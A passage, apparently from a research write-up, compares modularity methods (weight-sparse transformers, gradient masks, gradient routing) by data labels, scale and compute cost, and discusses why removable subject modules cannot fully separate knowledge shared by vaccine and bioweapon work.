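| Weight-sparse transformers | No subtasks for training, but tasks for finding circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Masks on weight gradients | Labels for some of the data | 254 million parameters | 5 to 6% of training computation |
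| Added modules with gradient routing | Labels for some of the data | 5 billion parameters | About 6% of training on core topics in the story test |

The L1 row doesn't give a performance loss because Shi, Ouyang and Qian mostly compare each subnetwork with the penalized network it came from, which leaves out any harm from the penalty itself.

Labeled training data makes it possible to separate subjects while restricting much less of the network. A penalty on all weights restricts every computation, including the many that nobody needs to separate. Gradient masks restrict only a few chosen subjects and leave the core as dense as before. This is why they work at larger scales, but they don't show how the core divides, so they don't help an engineer who later wants to remove a subject that has no module.

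Labels also cannot separate knowledge that two subjects both need. Much of what a model must know to help make vaccines also helps to make biological weapons. If training puts this knowledge in a removable module, removing the module also makes the model less able to help with vaccines. If training keeps it in the core, the model can still use it to help with weapons after the module is removed.
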